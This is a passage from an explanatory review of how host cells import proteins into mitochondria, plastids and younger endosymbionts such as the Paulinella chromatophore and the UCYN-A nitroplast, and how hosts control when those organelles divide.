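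The TIC complex is less well understood. Most evidence now favours Tic20 as its channel, but for many years the leading candidate was Tic110, partly because it is so abundant in the inner membrane. *Understanding protein import in diverse non-green plastids* describes the evidence against Tic110. Less than 5 per cent of it is attached to TOC complexes, its crystal structure doesn't look like a channel, and the plastids of parasites such as the malaria parasite import proteins without it.

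Plant cells also have to send the right proteins to mitochondria and to plastids. Plastid targeting sequences have extra unstructured stretches, including an uncharged beginning, which help to distinguish them from mitochondrial ones. Thale cress has several versions of the receptor Toc159, some of which mainly import proteins for photosynthesis and others proteins for other tasks. *Chloroplast protein translocation pathways and ubiquitin-dependent regulation at a glance* describes how the cell can change what its plastids become by changing the mix of these receptors.

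### Which parts came from the bacteria

The captured bacteria did not bring an import system with them. Bacteria have machinery for sending proteins out of the cell and placing them in its membranes, but Sørensen and colleagues point out that this machinery can't simply run in reverse. The import complexes instead combine old bacterial parts with new ones. Gross and Bhattacharya (2011), in *Endosymbiont or host*, and Caspari and Lafontaine (2021), in *The role of antimicrobial peptides in the evolution of endosymbiotic protein import*, disagree about how the complexes evolved, but the origins of several parts are reasonably clear:

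| Part | Function | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tom40 | Outer channel of mitochondria | Bacterial type of barrel, but no identified bacterial ancestor |
| Tom20 and Tom22 | Receptors | Host, with no known bacterial relatives |
| Tim17, Tim22 and Tim23 | Inner-membrane transport | Copies of a single gene of unknown origin |
| Tim44 | Attaches the motor | Ancestor of mitochondria |
| Mitochondrial processing peptidase | Removes the targeting sequence | Bacterial |
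| Toc75 | Outer channel of plastids | Ancestor of plastids, with its orientation reversed |
| Toc34 and Toc159 | Receptors | Host |
| Tic20 | Probable inner channel of plastids | Related to cyanobacterial proteins of unknown function |

The unknown origin of the Tim17 family matters because biologists used to cite the family as a clear example of inheritance from bacteria. A 1999 paper linked it to bacterial proteins that transport amino acids, based on a partial match of 52 amino acids in five proteins. Gross and Bhattacharya searched for this similarity but could not find it. One of their reviewers, Martijn Huynen, also failed to find it with a more sensitive method.

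The host's genome now encodes the mitochondrial sorting machinery, wherever the parts originally came from. Gross and Bhattacharya note that no mitochondrial genome sequenced by 2011 encoded any of it.

### Did import or gene transfer come first?

One side of this dispute holds that genes could not usefully leave the endosymbiont until the proteins they encode could be imported back into it. *VDAC*, a review of a mitochondrial pore, makes this argument, and Caspari and Lafontaine also call import crucial for large-scale gene transfer. The best evidence that import doesn't need gene transfer is the nitroplast, which imports host proteins although none of its genes are known to have moved to the host. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that gene transfer is not a precondition for this kind of integration.

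*Physiology, phylogeny, early evolution, and GAPDH* argues instead that genes moved before TOM and TIM existed. The first transferred genes would have made proteins that stayed in the cytoplasm, where some happened to be useful. Its main example is GAPDH, an enzyme that helps break down sugar. Eukaryotes do this in the cytoplasm, but their GAPDH gene resembles those of bacteria rather than archaea. If the gene came from the ancestor of mitochondria, the host benefited from it without having to import the protein into the organelle.

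That origin is doubtful. Gabaldón and Huynen (2007), in *From Endosymbiont to Host-Controlled Organelle*, built family trees for proteins from 144 genomes and found that the sugar-splitting pathway does not descend from alphaproteobacteria. The host may have acquired it from some other bacterium. The plastid-derived genes of thale cress are better evidence, because many of their proteins work outside the plastid. They show that a transferred gene can be useful without its protein being imported, but not that such genes moved before import began.

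The two positions conflict less if we distinguish two kinds of gene. A gene whose protein is useful in the cytoplasm could have moved to the host genome at any time. But an endosymbiont that still needed a protein inside could not lose its own gene for it until a substitute could get in. The genes that matter most for control are of this second kind, so import had to evolve before they could be lost.

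### How the first proteins could have got in

Protein import can't have begun with the modern machinery, because Tom40 needs existing TOM complexes to insert it into the membrane. A few host proteins may have first got in by accident. Fang, Vaitová and Hampl (2023) tested this in *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import*, using *Monocercomonoides exilis*, whose proteins have had no mitochondria to adapt to for at least 100 million years. They mixed its cytoplasmic proteins with hydrogenosomes, the reduced, hydrogen-producing mitochondria of the parasite *Trichomonas*, then used an enzyme to digest the proteins left outside.

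Nineteen *Monocercomonoides* proteins seemed to have entered the hydrogenosomes. The team then made living *Trichomonas* cells produce tagged versions of all 19 and confirmed that 14 were imported, although most of each protein usually stayed in the cytoplasm. Many were common enzymes for processing sugar, and software recognised a targeting signal in only a few. So proteins can be importable by chance. But hydrogenosomes already have import machinery, and the experiment doesn't show that these proteins would have entered a bacterium without any.

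Caspari and Lafontaine propose that import began as a bacterial defence against antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that many organisms use to kill bacteria, often by damaging their membranes. Some bacteria protect themselves by taking the peptides in and digesting them. If a mutation joined such a peptide to a host protein, the bacterium would have taken in both. Antimicrobial peptides and targeting sequences have similar helices, and each can partly perform the other's function. Synthetic targeting sequences can kill bacteria, and antimicrobial peptides have delivered a fluorescent protein into the mitochondria or chloroplast of a green alga.

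The resemblance could also have arisen independently, because both kinds of peptide have to interact with membranes. Fang and colleagues recount an experiment in which about a quarter of random ten-amino-acid sequences could direct a protein into yeast mitochondria. Caspari and Lafontaine reply that chance resemblance would not explain where the channels and the digesting enzymes came from. Their hypothesis offers an explanation for both, but the evidence from living organisms can show only that such a route was possible.

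Gross and Bhattacharya give the host a larger role. Their "outsiders' hypothesis" proposes that the endosymbiont's genome decayed, which would have harmed a host that already relied on the endosymbiont. Selection would then have favoured hosts that could replace the failing functions, first in the outer membrane, which host proteins could reach, and later further in. Gáspár Jékely, another reviewer, asked what a host would gain from replacing outer-membrane proteins. He saw more merit in Cavalier-Smith's proposal that the host first inserted a carrier for ATP, which would have benefited the host immediately. Gross and Bhattacharya replied that a carrier could not have reached the inner membrane before something let it through the outer one.

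### The ADP/ATP carrier

The ADP/ATP carrier, whenever it arrived, shows what a host can do by importing proteins into an organelle. When a cell uses ATP for energy, it turns most of it into ADP, which mitochondria recharge into ATP. Neither molecule can cross the inner membrane unaided. The carrier binds ADP outside this membrane, releases it into the matrix, then carries ATP out. The matrix is electrically negative relative to the outside, and ATP has one more negative charge than ADP, so the voltage favours moving ATP out and ADP in. According to *Membrane potential stimulates ADP import and ATP export*, the carriers in a person's body move roughly that person's weight in ADP and ATP each day.

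The carrier belongs to a protein family that exists only in eukaryotes, and Gross and Bhattacharya consider the family a host invention. A nuclear gene encodes the carrier, and a separate complex, TIM22, inserts it into the inner membrane. Other members of the family carry amino acids, vitamins and other small molecules. The family has 35 members in yeast and 53 in people, according to *Biogenesis and function of the mitochondrial solute carrier (SLC25) family in yeast*. These host-made proteins handle much of the chemical traffic between the organelle and the rest of the cell.

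Some bacteria that live inside cells have an unrelated protein that does the reverse, taking ATP from the host and giving back ADP. *Phylogenomic Reconstruction Indicates Mitochondrial Ancestor Was an Energy Parasite* infers that the ancestor of mitochondria had one too. If so, the host's carrier reversed the flow of energy. But the gene for the bacterial protein probably moved between distant bacterial lineages long ago, so it is harder to establish whether any one ancestor had it.

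The location of the carrier's gene also affects a conflict of interest between the host and the endosymbiont. *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding the Origin of Eukaryotes* points out that an endosymbiont that gives away ATP should multiply more slowly than one that keeps it. If the endosymbiont had the gene for the carrier, a mutant could lose the gene, keep its ATP and outgrow the others. With the gene in the nucleus, no mutation in the endosymbiont's DNA can delete it. A mutant could still cheat in other ways, but it would still have the host's carrier in its membrane.

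### What import does to independence

Gabaldón and Huynen traced at least 842 protein families back to the ancestor of mitochondria and compared them with the proteins of modern yeast and human mitochondria. They found that eukaryotic proteins had replaced the bacterial ones for copying DNA, reading genes, transporting molecules and dividing, and they write that the host "has hijacked the proto-mitochondrion".

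Relying on the host for proteins makes an organelle more dependent than relying on it for food. Sørensen and colleagues argue that an endosymbiont that receives only small molecules from its host should in theory be able to live outside it, if someone supplied the right ones. A mitochondrion would need a continuous supply of hundreds of specific proteins, most of them unfolded and carrying targeting signals, and only a cell with the genes for these proteins makes them. To live alone again, it would have to regain those genes, but genes move almost entirely from the organelle to the nucleus.

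Even the few proteins that a mitochondrion makes for itself depend on imported ones. Human mitochondrial DNA encodes COX1, a central part of the enzyme that passes electrons to oxygen. Nguyen and Li report that the mitochondrion's ribosomes stall partway through making COX1 if COX4, a partner protein encoded in the nucleus, has not arrived. The cell can reduce import as a whole. When protein production in the cytoplasm slows, an enzyme in the mitochondrion destroys more of a short-lived human version of Tim17, which lowers the capacity for import.

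Failed import harms the host. Some mutant forms of the ADP/ATP carrier get stuck in the TOM complex, and the proteins blocked behind them build up in the cytoplasm, where they can kill the cell. Such blockages contribute to muscle wasting and the loss of nerve cells. Healthy cells respond by making less protein and by pulling the stuck chains out of the channel and destroying them.

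## How does the host control when the organelle multiplies?

Some of the proteins that a host sends to its organelles divide them in two. As with the aphid's bacteria, selection inside a cell favours whichever endosymbionts multiply fastest, even if this harms the host. A host can limit this by controlling the division of its organelles, the copying of their DNA and their destruction. In plants and animals, nuclear genes encode most of the machinery for all three, but the host controls the timing of some of these processes much more closely than others.

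### The rings that divide bacteria and plastids

Most bacteria divide by tightening a ring of a protein called FtsZ around the middle of the cell, just inside the membrane. *Chloroplast Z-ring dynamics is governed by conserved core regions* (Cao, Porter and colleagues, 2025) describes how the ring forms. FtsZ molecules that carry GTP join end to end into filaments, which overlap to form the ring. The ring attaches to the membrane and gathers the other proteins needed for division. When an FtsZ molecule splits its GTP, it binds less tightly to its neighbour and drops off, then picks up new GTP and can join again. The ring can't tighten properly without this constant turnover.

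A bacterium also has to divide in the right place. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, uses three Min proteins for this. MinC and MinD prevent FtsZ from forming filaments. MinE moves back and forth between the ends of the cell and clears the other two from the middle, so the ring forms there. Cells without MinD divide off centre and produce tiny offspring, while cells without MinE do not start dividing.

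Plants still use the bacterial proteins FtsZ, MinD and MinE to divide their plastids, but the genes for all three are now in the nucleus. Fujiwara and Itoh (2026) explain in *Visualization of the chloroplast MinE ring in living mesophyll cells* that too much MinD stops a chloroplast dividing, while too much MinE makes it divide unevenly or in several places at once. They attached a fluorescent tag to MinE in thale cress and found that it formed a ring around the middle of dividing chloroplasts, whereas the *E. coli* model predicts that it would be on one side of the division site. The proteins therefore no longer seem to work as they do in *E. coli*.

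The FtsZ ring lies inside both of the plastid's membranes, and the host adds another ring outside them. This second ring contains dynamin, one of a family of proteins that eukaryotes use to pinch and cut membranes. The family probably has a distant bacterial ancestor, according to *FtsZ-less prokaryotic cell division*, but it is unclear what the related proteins do in living bacteria.

*The cellular machineries responsible for the division of endosymbiotic organelles* (Yoshida, 2018) describes experiments on both rings in the red alga *Cyanidioschyzon merolae*, which has one plastid and one mitochondrion. The plastid's outer ring is a bundle of filaments made of linked glucose molecules, which dynamin appears to tie together. When Yoshida's group isolated the rings and dissolved the plastid membranes with detergent, the rings tightened by themselves. The group also stretched the rings with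 a laser to about four times their original length. They sprang back when released, but rings without dynamin did not. This suggests that the host's dynamin supplies much of the force that divides the plastid.

### Mitochondria without the bacterial ring

The mitochondrion of *C. merolae* divides in a similar way, with FtsZ on the inside and dynamin on the outside. Animals have lost the inner ring, and no known animal genome has a gene for FtsZ (Ryan and Naylor, 2026, *Inhibition of mitochondrial dynamics in Dictyostelium discoideum*). Animal mitochondria therefore depend on the host's proteins to divide them from the outside.

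In mammals, the endoplasmic reticulum touches the mitochondrion and marks a place where DNA is being copied. Actin and myosin, proteins that also make muscles contract, begin to squeeze the mitochondrion there. A dynamin-like protein called DRP1 then coils around the narrowed part. As DRP1 splits GTP, it changes shape and tightens the coil until the mitochondrion divides.

The protein DRP1 moves between the surrounding fluid and the surface of the mitochondrion, and its activity changes with stress and the cell's metabolic state. Only some of the DRP1 clusters on a mitochondrion go on to divide it, according to *DRP1 and MID49 co-diffusion scans mitochondria for fission*. Mice that lack DRP1 die as embryos, with abnormal hearts and placentas. The host can therefore adjust how often its mitochondria divide, but it can't do without their division.

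The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* has kept two FtsZ-like proteins, FszA and FszB. Cells without FszA have elongated mitochondria, as we would expect if division were failing. Ryan and Naylor made four strains that each overproduced one of the proteins with a fluorescent tag on one end or the other. Three of the four divided their mitochondria less often than normal cells. But FszA was seldom at the site of division, so it may affect division indirectly rather than by forming a ring.

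### Copying the organelle's DNA

An organelle can contain many copies of its DNA, so controlling its division does not by itself control how many copies a cell has. In humans, nuclear genes also encode proteins that mitochondria need to maintain their DNA. These include the enzymes Twinkle, which unwinds the two strands of DNA, and polymerase gamma, which builds new strands, as well as TFAM, which packages the DNA and helps switch on its genes. The amount of TFAM also affects how much mitochondrial DNA there is. Mice with only one working copy of the TFAM gene have less mitochondrial DNA than normal, and mice that make extra TFAM have more.

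The host's control over the timing is much looser. A cell copies each of its chromosomes once before it divides, during a stage called S phase, and has several safeguards against copying any part twice. But cells copy mitochondrial DNA throughout the cell cycle, and even nerve cells that will never divide again go on replacing it. In 1977, Daniel Bogenhagen and David Clayton reported that mouse cells pick mitochondrial DNA molecules for copying at random, so a cell can copy one molecule several times and another not at all.

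Suppose a cell has 1,000 of these molecules and needs 2,000 before it divides. If it picks one at random to copy each time, including those it has just made, about half of the original 1,000 will never be copied. Each of the others will have become three molecules on average. The host can keep the total near 2,000 without controlling which molecules are copied, so variants that are copied more often than the rest can become more common.

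### Destroying faulty mitochondria

Cells can also reduce their number of mitochondria by digesting them (mitophagy). *Mitochondrial membrane synthesis, remodelling and cellular trafficking* distinguishes two kinds of division. An even split increases the number of mitochondria, and the cell coordinates it with the cell cycle. An uneven split produces one healthy mitochondrion and a smaller, failing one, which the cell then digests. Ryan and Naylor describe how damaged material can collect at one end of a mitochondrion before it splits, so the cell loses only the faulty part.

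The best-understood way cells identify faulty mitochondria relies on protein import. Cells constantly make a protein called PINK1, and healthy mitochondria import it and break it down. If the voltage that drives import fails, PINK1 builds up on the outside of the mitochondrion and activates another protein, Parkin. The two proteins cover the mitochondrion's surface with a small tag called ubiquitin, and the cell then wraps the mitochondrion in a membrane and delivers it to a compartment full of digestive enzymes. Nuclear genes encode PINK1, Parkin and the digestive machinery.

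This kind of mitophagy depends on how well a mitochondrion works, which is only an indirect guide to the state of its DNA. A mitochondrion with some faulty DNA can keep its voltage if it has enough good copies. Mitochondria also fuse with one another and exchange DNA. Ryan and Naylor note that fusion can rescue a failing mitochondrion in skeletal muscle, but that it can also hide the effects of a harmful mutation and so protect the faulty DNA from mitophagy.

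### Division in step with the cell

Animal cells usually have many mitochondria, so both daughter cells will probably receive some even if the timing of mitochondrial division is imprecise. If an alga has only one plastid, the plastid must divide before the cell does, or one daughter will have none. *Prospective function of FtsZ proteins in the secondary plastid of chlorarachniophyte algae* reports that such algae generally switch on the nuclear genes for plastid division only at certain stages of the cell cycle. *C. merolae* and some green algae, for example, make most of the RNA for their plastid FtsZ during S phase.

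*Regulation of chloroplast and nucleomorph replication by the cell cycle* (Onuma, Mishra and Miyagishima, 2017) examines this timing in the alga *Guillardia theta*. One of its ancestors took in a whole red alga, which already had a plastid. The red alga's nucleus survives as a remnant called the nucleomorph, with about 500 genes. Both the nucleomorph and the plastid have to divide once each time the cell does.

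The team gave the algae 8 hours of light and 16 hours of darkness, which made about 30 per cent of the cells divide at roughly the same time. They measured the activity of genes in the nucleus, the nucleomorph and the plastid. The nucleomorph needs histones, the proteins that package DNA, but the gene for one of them, H2A, is in the host's nucleus. The cells made RNA from this gene mainly around the host's S phase, when the nucleus copies its DNA. The activity of the nucleomorph's own genes for another histone and for cell-cycle proteins stayed roughly constant throughout. DNA copying peaked in the host's nucleus 6 to 8 hours after the lights came on, and in the nucleomorph at 10 to 12 hours.

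Onuma and colleagues conclude that the nucleomorph no longer controls its own timing and that the host now probably does so by supplying proteins such as H2A. They did not test this by removing H2A or supplying it at the wrong time. But a similar arrangement has evolved in the chlorarachniophytes, a second group of algae, which took in a green alga independently. Their nuclei supply two histones and several DNA-copying proteins to the nucleomorph, also around S phase.

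The results for the plastid were similar but less complete. The gene for its FtsZ is in the nucleomorph, and the amount of the protein in the cells stayed nearly constant. An FtsZ ring surrounded the plastid even when it was not dividing, so the ring alone does not start division. When the team stopped the host early in S phase with a drug, no cells with two separate plastids appeared, although the FtsZ gene's activity followed its usual daily pattern.

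Most likely, a protein from the host's nucleus makes the plastid start to constrict. Onuma and colleagues could not identify it, because the nucleus of *G. theta* has no recognisable relatives of the known plastid-division genes. But the drug blocks DNA synthesis, and they acknowledge that it may have stopped the plastid from copying its own DNA, which could have prevented division without any signal from the host.

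The timing of the host's division can also depend on the plastid. *Insights into the Mechanisms of Chloroplast Division* describes a checkpoint in the alga *C. merolae* that the cell normally can't pass until its plastid has begun to divide. The checkpoint probably helps the alga keep its plastid permanently, but it also means a plastid that fails to divide can stop its host from dividing.

### A bacterium that needs its host to divide

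Mitochondria and plastids are too old to show which kind of control came first. *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled organism that lives in insect guts, has a much younger partnership with a bacterium. Each cell contains one bacterium, whose ancestor entered the host's lineage 40 to 120 million years ago. The bacterium supplies its host with haem, amino acids and the building blocks of DNA. It has lost most of the genes that bacteria need to divide but still has the gene for FtsZ. *The Bacterium Endosymbiont of Crithidia deanei Undergoes Coordinated Division*, which uses an older name for the host, found that the bacterium divides before the host's nucleus does. Each daughter cell then inherits one bacterium.

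Catta-Preta, Brum and colleagues (2015), in *Endosymbiosis in trypanosomatid protozoa*, tested whether the bacterium could divide without new host proteins. They used cycloheximide, a drug that stops eukaryotes from making proteins but doesn't affect bacterial ribosomes. Within hours, about 80 per cent of the cells contained a single bacterium that had copied its DNA and narrowed in the middle but had not split. When the team used another drug to stop the host from copying its DNA, the bacterial DNA kept multiplying until most cells had four clusters of it beside a single nucleus. The host therefore controlled the bacterium's division but not the copying of the bacterium's DNA.

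These experiments did not identify the host proteins involved. Catta-Preta and colleagues also tried a drug that blocks mitochondrial dynamin, but the bacterium divided normally. They suggested that the bacterium might divide without dynamin, or that the drug might not work in this species. Nowack's group later found that the host uses a dynamin-like protein, ETP9, to divide the bacterium, which favours the second explanation.

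ETP9 probably evolved from a copy of the host's existing gene for a dynamin that helps to divide mitochondria. It appears to form a contracting ring around the outside of the bacterium, much like the outer ring of a plastid. In *Host-encoded ETP2 is involved in recruiting the dynamin-like protein ETP9*, Maurya, Cadena and colleagues (2025) describe reducing the amount of ETP9. The bacteria still formed FtsZ rings, but they grew into long filaments instead of dividing, and their hosts became misshapen. The group could not delete both copies of the ETP9 gene, which suggests that the host can't live without it.

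Maurya and colleagues then investigated a second host protein, ETP2, which gathers at the same place. They disrupted both copies of its gene and examined 425 cells:

| Condition of the cells | Share |
|---|---|
| Normal, with one bacterium of the usual shape | 45% |
| Misshapen, with a long undivided bacterium | 32% |
| No bacterium | 20% |
| Two nearly separate host cells, still joined by an undivided bacterium | 3% |

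When the team made the same change in a strain that had no bacteria, the cells looked normal. ETP2 therefore seems to work only on the bacterium, and the hosts become misshapen because the bacterium fails to divide. The team obtained the mutant only once, but they saw the same long bacteria when they stopped ordinary cells from making ETP2 by a different method.

ETP2 helps to bring ETP9 to the division site. In cells without enough ETP2, FtsZ still gathered at several points along the bacterium, but ETP9 was scattered in spots and no longer formed its ring. In cells without enough ETP9, ETP2 still formed rings, so it does not need ETP9 to reach the site. What brings ETP2 there is unknown. The 45 per cent of mutant cells that looked normal show that ETP9 can sometimes reach the site without complete ETP2, perhaps because the mutants still made a fragment of ETP2 or because ETP9 can attach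 to the bacterium's membrane unaided.

### Control before large-scale gene transfer

Hammond, Chmelová and colleagues (2026), in *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, looked for more host proteins in or on the bacterium. They broke the cells open gently and spun the contents in a centrifuge at increasing speeds. Proteins from the same part of a cell tend to settle together, so the team could work out where thousands of them belonged. They assigned 430 proteins to the bacterium, 11 of which came from genes in the host's nucleus. Four of the 11, including ETP2, were already known. The team confirmed a fifth, ETP10, with a fluorescent tag, and the other six are still predictions.

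The full number of host proteins that act on the bacterium is probably higher. The method did not place ETP9 with the bacterium, because ETP9 attaches to it only briefly, late in division. It also did not place ETP7 and ETP8, which earlier work had found there, because they were too scarce.

All the host proteins identified so far seem to have originated in the host rather than the bacterium. Hammond and colleagues know of only one gene that moved from the bacterium to the nucleus. Its protein works in the glycosomes, compartments where the host breaks down sugar, rather than in the bacterium. There it makes proline, an amino acid that the bacterium needs and can't make. The team has found no sign of the large-scale gene transfer that occurred in mitochondria and plastids, though they would need to study the proteins' ancestry further to rule out other transfers.

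*Angomonas* shows that a host can gain control over an endosymbiont's division before many of the endosymbiont's genes have moved to the host nucleus. The bacterium lost its division genes, and the host replaced their function with a modified copy of a host gene and with new proteins such as ETP2. The chromatophore of the amoeba *Paulinella* and the nitroplast also divide in step with their hosts. These cases make it plausible that hosts also controlled the division of mitochondria and plastids before many genes moved to the nucleus, but they do not establish it.

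The bacterium still has some influence over division. It makes FtsZ, and its Min proteins probably determine where the FtsZ ring forms. But it depends on the host for much of its food. Hammond and colleagues found that it lacks the first three enzymes for breaking down glucose, so it probably relies on the glycosomes beside it for partly processed sugar as well as for proline.

Strains differ in how much the host depends on the bacterium. Researchers have used antibiotics to remove the bacterium from at least one strain, which survives without it in the laboratory on a rich diet. Every attempt to do the same with another strain, ATCC PRA-265, has failed so far, and its cells die if they lose the bacterium. Maurya and colleagues disrupted ETP2 in this strain, so the mutant cells that had lost their bacterium, one fifth of the mutants, were probably dying.

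## Have other bacteria become organelles more recently?

At least two bacteria have become organelles, or come very close, within the last 150 million years. The amoeba *Paulinella* photosynthesizes with the descendants of a cyanobacterium that entered its lineage roughly 100 million years ago. The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* gets nitrogen from a different cyanobacterium, which has been in its lineage for about as long. Both cyanobacteria import hundreds of proteins from their hosts, unlike the bacterium in *Angomonas*. These two newer organelles are about a twentieth as old as mitochondria and still have many genes that the older organelles have lost, so they show stages that mitochondria and plastids passed through too long ago to leave a record. Researchers have also tried to start the process by putting bacteria into new hosts, so far with limited success.

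### The chromatophore of *Paulinella*

Each photosynthetic *Paulinella* amoeba contains two green bodies called chromatophores. Sørensen and colleagues date the capture of the chromatophores' ancestor to between 90 and 140 million years ago. A chromatophore has about 140 times the volume of its free-living relatives, though it still looks more like a cyanobacterium than a plastid. It divides in step with the amoeba, and one of the pair passes to the new cell. Gabr, Stephens and Bhattacharya (2022) write in *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control* that neither partner can survive alone.

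The chromatophore's genome has about 1 million base pairs and some 870 protein-coding genes, roughly a third of what its ancestor had. Few of the missing genes moved to the amoeba's nucleus, with published counts ranging from about 40 to 70. The amoeba has acquired more genes, about 170, from other bacteria.

Most of the proteins the chromatophore imports come from the host's own genes. In *The Puzzle of Metabolite Exchange*, Oberleitner, Poschmann and colleagues (2020) report that their group had earlier detected about 200 host-made proteins in isolated chromatophores. The longer ones share a targeting sequence of about 200 amino acids, and a search for this sequence among the amoeba's other proteins raised the total to more than 400 probable imports. There is direct evidence of import for two small parts of photosystem I. Researchers labelled newly made proteins while blocking either bacterial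 or eukaryotic ribosomes, and found that the host's ribosomes make both parts, which then join others made inside the chromatophore.

These proteins seem to travel through the Golgi apparatus, which eukaryotic cells use to sort and ship proteins. Mitochondria and plastids import most of their proteins directly from the fluid around them, so *Paulinella* seems to have evolved its own way of getting proteins into an endosymbiont.

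Oberleitner and colleagues also looked for host-made carriers in the chromatophore's inner membrane, like the ADP/ATP carrier in mitochondria. Such carriers seemed likely because the chromatophore has genes for only about 19 transporters that probably work in this membrane, compared with about 89 in a free-living relative, and most of the 19 carry simple ions rather than sugars or amino acids. But the team found no host-made carriers among the proteins they identified in chromatophore membranes. They found groups of short host proteins with shapes suited to sitting in or on a membrane, and they suspect that these proteins make it more permeable.

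Some of the short imported proteins also kill *E. coli* at high concentrations. This fits Caspari and Lafontaine's proposal that protein import began as a defence against antimicrobial peptides, although the tests probably used far higher concentrations than those inside the amoeba.

### Control through a few missing genes

Gabr and colleagues argue that the amoeba gained control over the chromatophore in a few steps, because the chromatophore lost genes at critical points in its chemistry. The chromatophore needs nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, to copy its DNA. Cells make one family of nucleotides from the precursor IMP and the other from the precursor UMP. The team searched both genomes of *Paulinella micropora* for the genes needed at each step of making nucleotides.

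The chromatophore has lost most of its genes for making IMP, while the nucleus has the full set. For UMP, the chromatophore can still make the enzymes for five of the six steps. Only the nucleus has genes for the remaining step, and one of them encodes a protein with the sequence that targets proteins to the chromatophore. Losing that one gene therefore made the whole pathway inside the chromatophore depend on an imported enzyme.

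The machinery that copies the chromatophore's DNA is also mixed, with 13 known proteins. The chromatophore alone has the genes for eight of them, and the nucleus alone has those for four, including DNA ligase, which joins newly made stretches of DNA. Both genomes have a gene for the last protein, but the nuclear version may not work. Gabr and colleagues found no sign that any of the host's replacement genes came from the chromatophore. They suggest that the chromatophore's eight unshared genes are harder to replace because their proteins bind closely to one another, and the chromatophore has to make them in the right proportions.

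A second species, *P. chromatophora*, has almost the same pattern of losses, so most of them probably occurred before the two species split about 60 million years ago. That is early compared with the history of plastids. But if the capture took place 90 to 140 million years ago, at least 30 million years passed between the capture and the split. The losses could have happened at any point in that period, and the amoeba may have controlled the chromatophore in other ways before then.

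The evidence that the chromatophore depends on the amoeba is also stronger than the evidence that the amoeba controls it. If the amoeba timed the chromatophore's division by supplying these proteins, it would have to vary the supply. Among the genes for DNA-copying proteins targeted to the chromatophore, two were more active at night, but those for DNA ligase and another enzyme stayed at a low, steady level. The cells may not all have been dividing at the same time, which could have hidden a pattern. Gabr and colleagues acknowledge that their case rests on which genes are present in each genome, and that researchers still need to test whether changes in the host's genes alter the chromatophore's supply of nucleotides.

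Researchers have also proposed that the host can slow the chromatophore's growth. Starved bacteria slow their own growth with a signalling molecule called ppGpp. The amoeba makes an enzyme, apparently for export to the chromatophore, that converts between ppGpp and a closely related molecule. But the chromatophore still has its own gene for making and destroying ppGpp, so it could reverse the slowdown.

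### The nitroplast

Living things need nitrogen, but most cannot use nitrogen gas from the air. Some bacteria and archaea can "fix" it, or turn it into ammonia. In 1998 the marine scientist Jonathan Zehr found DNA from an unknown nitrogen-fixing cyanobacterium in Pacific seawater, and his team named the organism UCYN-A. It turned out to live inside the alga *B. bigelowii*. The palaeontologist Kyoko Hagino made more than 300 sampling expeditions over more than a decade before she could grow the alga in culture, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Scientists discover first nitrogen-fixing organelle* (2024).

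UCYN-A has evolved with its hosts for about 91 million years. Its genome has just over 1.4 million base pairs and about 1,200 protein-coding genes. It has kept a full set of genes for fixing nitrogen but lost those for fixing carbon and for oxygen-producing photosynthesis. It therefore relies on its host alga for carbon compounds, and it supplies the alga with nitrogen in return.

The case for calling UCYN-A an organelle, or nitroplast, comes mainly from *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024), by Tyler Coale and colleagues. They used X-rays to image algae at different stages of division. Coale told the science journalist Jake Buehler that the organelles line up and divide one after another in a fixed order, and that UCYN-A divides as part of that sequence. Each daughter cell then inherits one UCYN-A. Larger species of the alga also have larger UCYN-A, and in a separate study,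 Zehr and others used a model to attribute this to nutrient exchange between the partners.

Coale and colleagues then compared the proteins in isolated UCYN-A with those in whole algal cells. More than 350 proteins encoded in the host's genome were more abundant in UCYN-A, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Beyond Endosymbiosis* (2024). These include enzymes for making amino acids and nucleotides that UCYN-A can't make by itself. UCYN-A has lost the gene for an enzyme that nearly all bacteria need to start building proteins, and another of these host proteins replaces that enzyme.

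Proteins can also become more abundant in such a sample by sticking to the outside of the bacterium, but two findings make import much more likely. First, 62 per cent of the more abundant proteins had an extra segment at the opposite end of the chain from most mitochondrial targeting sequences. The team found these proteins in UCYN-A without the segment, which suggests that something cuts it off as they enter. Second, the enzymes among the more abundant proteins closely match the ones UCYN-A is missing.

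Later work has generally accepted these findings. Li, Coale and colleagues (2026), in *Diel remodeling and cellular integration of the nitroplast*, treat UCYN-A as an established organelle and study how it fits into the cell's architecture, though several of them worked on the original discovery. *Living together*, from a different group, also counts it as the fourth time a bacterium has given eukaryotes a new function by becoming an organelle. The remaining disagreement is largely about definitions. UCYN-A fails Cavalier-Smith and Lee's test because none of its genes are known to have moved to the nucleus, but it meets Nowack's, which is based on dependence.

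In *Comparative Genomics Insights Into the Evolutionary Disparities*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the evidence for a nitroplast comes from one type of UCYN-A, called UCYN-A2, which is a reason not to extend the label to other types too quickly. They compared seven genomes and found that UCYN-A2 shares 88 per cent of its gene families with another type, UCYN-A1, but that the two differ in many details. UCYN-A1 seems to be more tightly bound to its host.

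The alga that hosts UCYN-A2 can live without it. Suzuki, Kawachi and colleagues (2021) reported in *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* that the alga can lose its UCYN-A when grown in a culture with added nitrogen compounds. This does not by itself rule out calling UCYN-A an organelle, since *Monocercomonoides* appears to have lost even its mitochondria. But that loss happened over evolutionary time, whereas the alga can lose UCYN-A in a laboratory culture. UCYN-A needs host proteins for some of its most basic functions, while the alga seems to need UCYN-A only where nitrogen is scarce.

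### Attempts to start the process in the laboratory

Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) report in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi* that other teams have put engineered *E. coli* and cyanobacteria into yeast, but neither attempt produced a stable endosymbiosis under strict selection. Giger's team worked instead with the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus*. Some of its strains naturally contain the bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which makes a toxin that protects the fungus from predators. These strains can't form spores without the bacterium. Other strains never carry it and form spores on their own. The team wanted to know whether one of these other strains could acquire the bacterium.

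The researchers softened the fungus's cell wall with enzymes and injected bacteria through a needle with an opening less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. They first tried *E. coli*, which normally lives outside cells. It multiplied quickly and formed clumps, and the fungus built internal walls around them. Parts of the fungus without bacteria kept growing normally. The team found no *E. coli* in the spores, although their method could have detected one colonised spore in a million.

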